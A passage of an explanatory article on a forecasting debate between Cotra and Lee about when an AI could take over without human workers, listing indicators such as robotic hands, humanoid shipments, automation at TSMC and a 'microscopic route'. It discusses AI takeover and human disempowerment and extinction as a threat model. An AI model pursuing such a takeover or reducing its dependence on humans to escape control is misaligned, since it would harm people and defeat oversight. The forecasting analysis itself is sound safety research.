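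Needing human workers would therefore delay extinction without making a takeover much less likely. One commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans* says of the future generally that humans could spend a while disempowered before dying. The length of that period would depend on how quickly the AI could replace its last human workers, unless people regained control first.

### What would change their minds

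Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years:

- **Robotic hands.** Cotra wants a graph of how fast they are improving. She also asks whether engineers could build an excellent hand today for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle is cost, which experience tends to bring down. If they couldn't, the obstacle is knowledge.
- **Humanoids.** They would track how many manufacturers make, what the robots can do, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee cares most about cost and repairs.
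- **General robot skills.** Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. If this technology stopped improving, Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route.
- **Automation of AI production.** Somebody could go through TSMC, its suppliers and the power industry and record which jobs people do and which machines do. On Cotra's timeline, machines should take over more of them within a few years.
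- **People needed.** Cotra wants an estimate of how many humans it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, and how many could die today without affecting the AIs. She would then follow how the number falls.

Lee and Cotra would interpret some of the results differently. Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". If robotics advances quickly but few of the new machines are humanoids, he would conclude that people still do an essential part of most jobs and specialised machines do the rest. Cotra would also count progress by specialised machines, as long as people did less and less of the work.

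Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments rose rapidly in 2026, but much of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops, and robots that greet visitors don't help keep a data centre running. A better test of Lee's view would be whether factories order more humanoids after a year of paying for their repairs.

The microscopic route would hardly show up in any of these measurements. Cotra thinks it is hard to give that route a very low probability, while Lee expects radically new technology to take much longer, even for a superintelligence. If that route worked, the number of humans an AI depended on could fall from millions to almost none without anyone building more robots.
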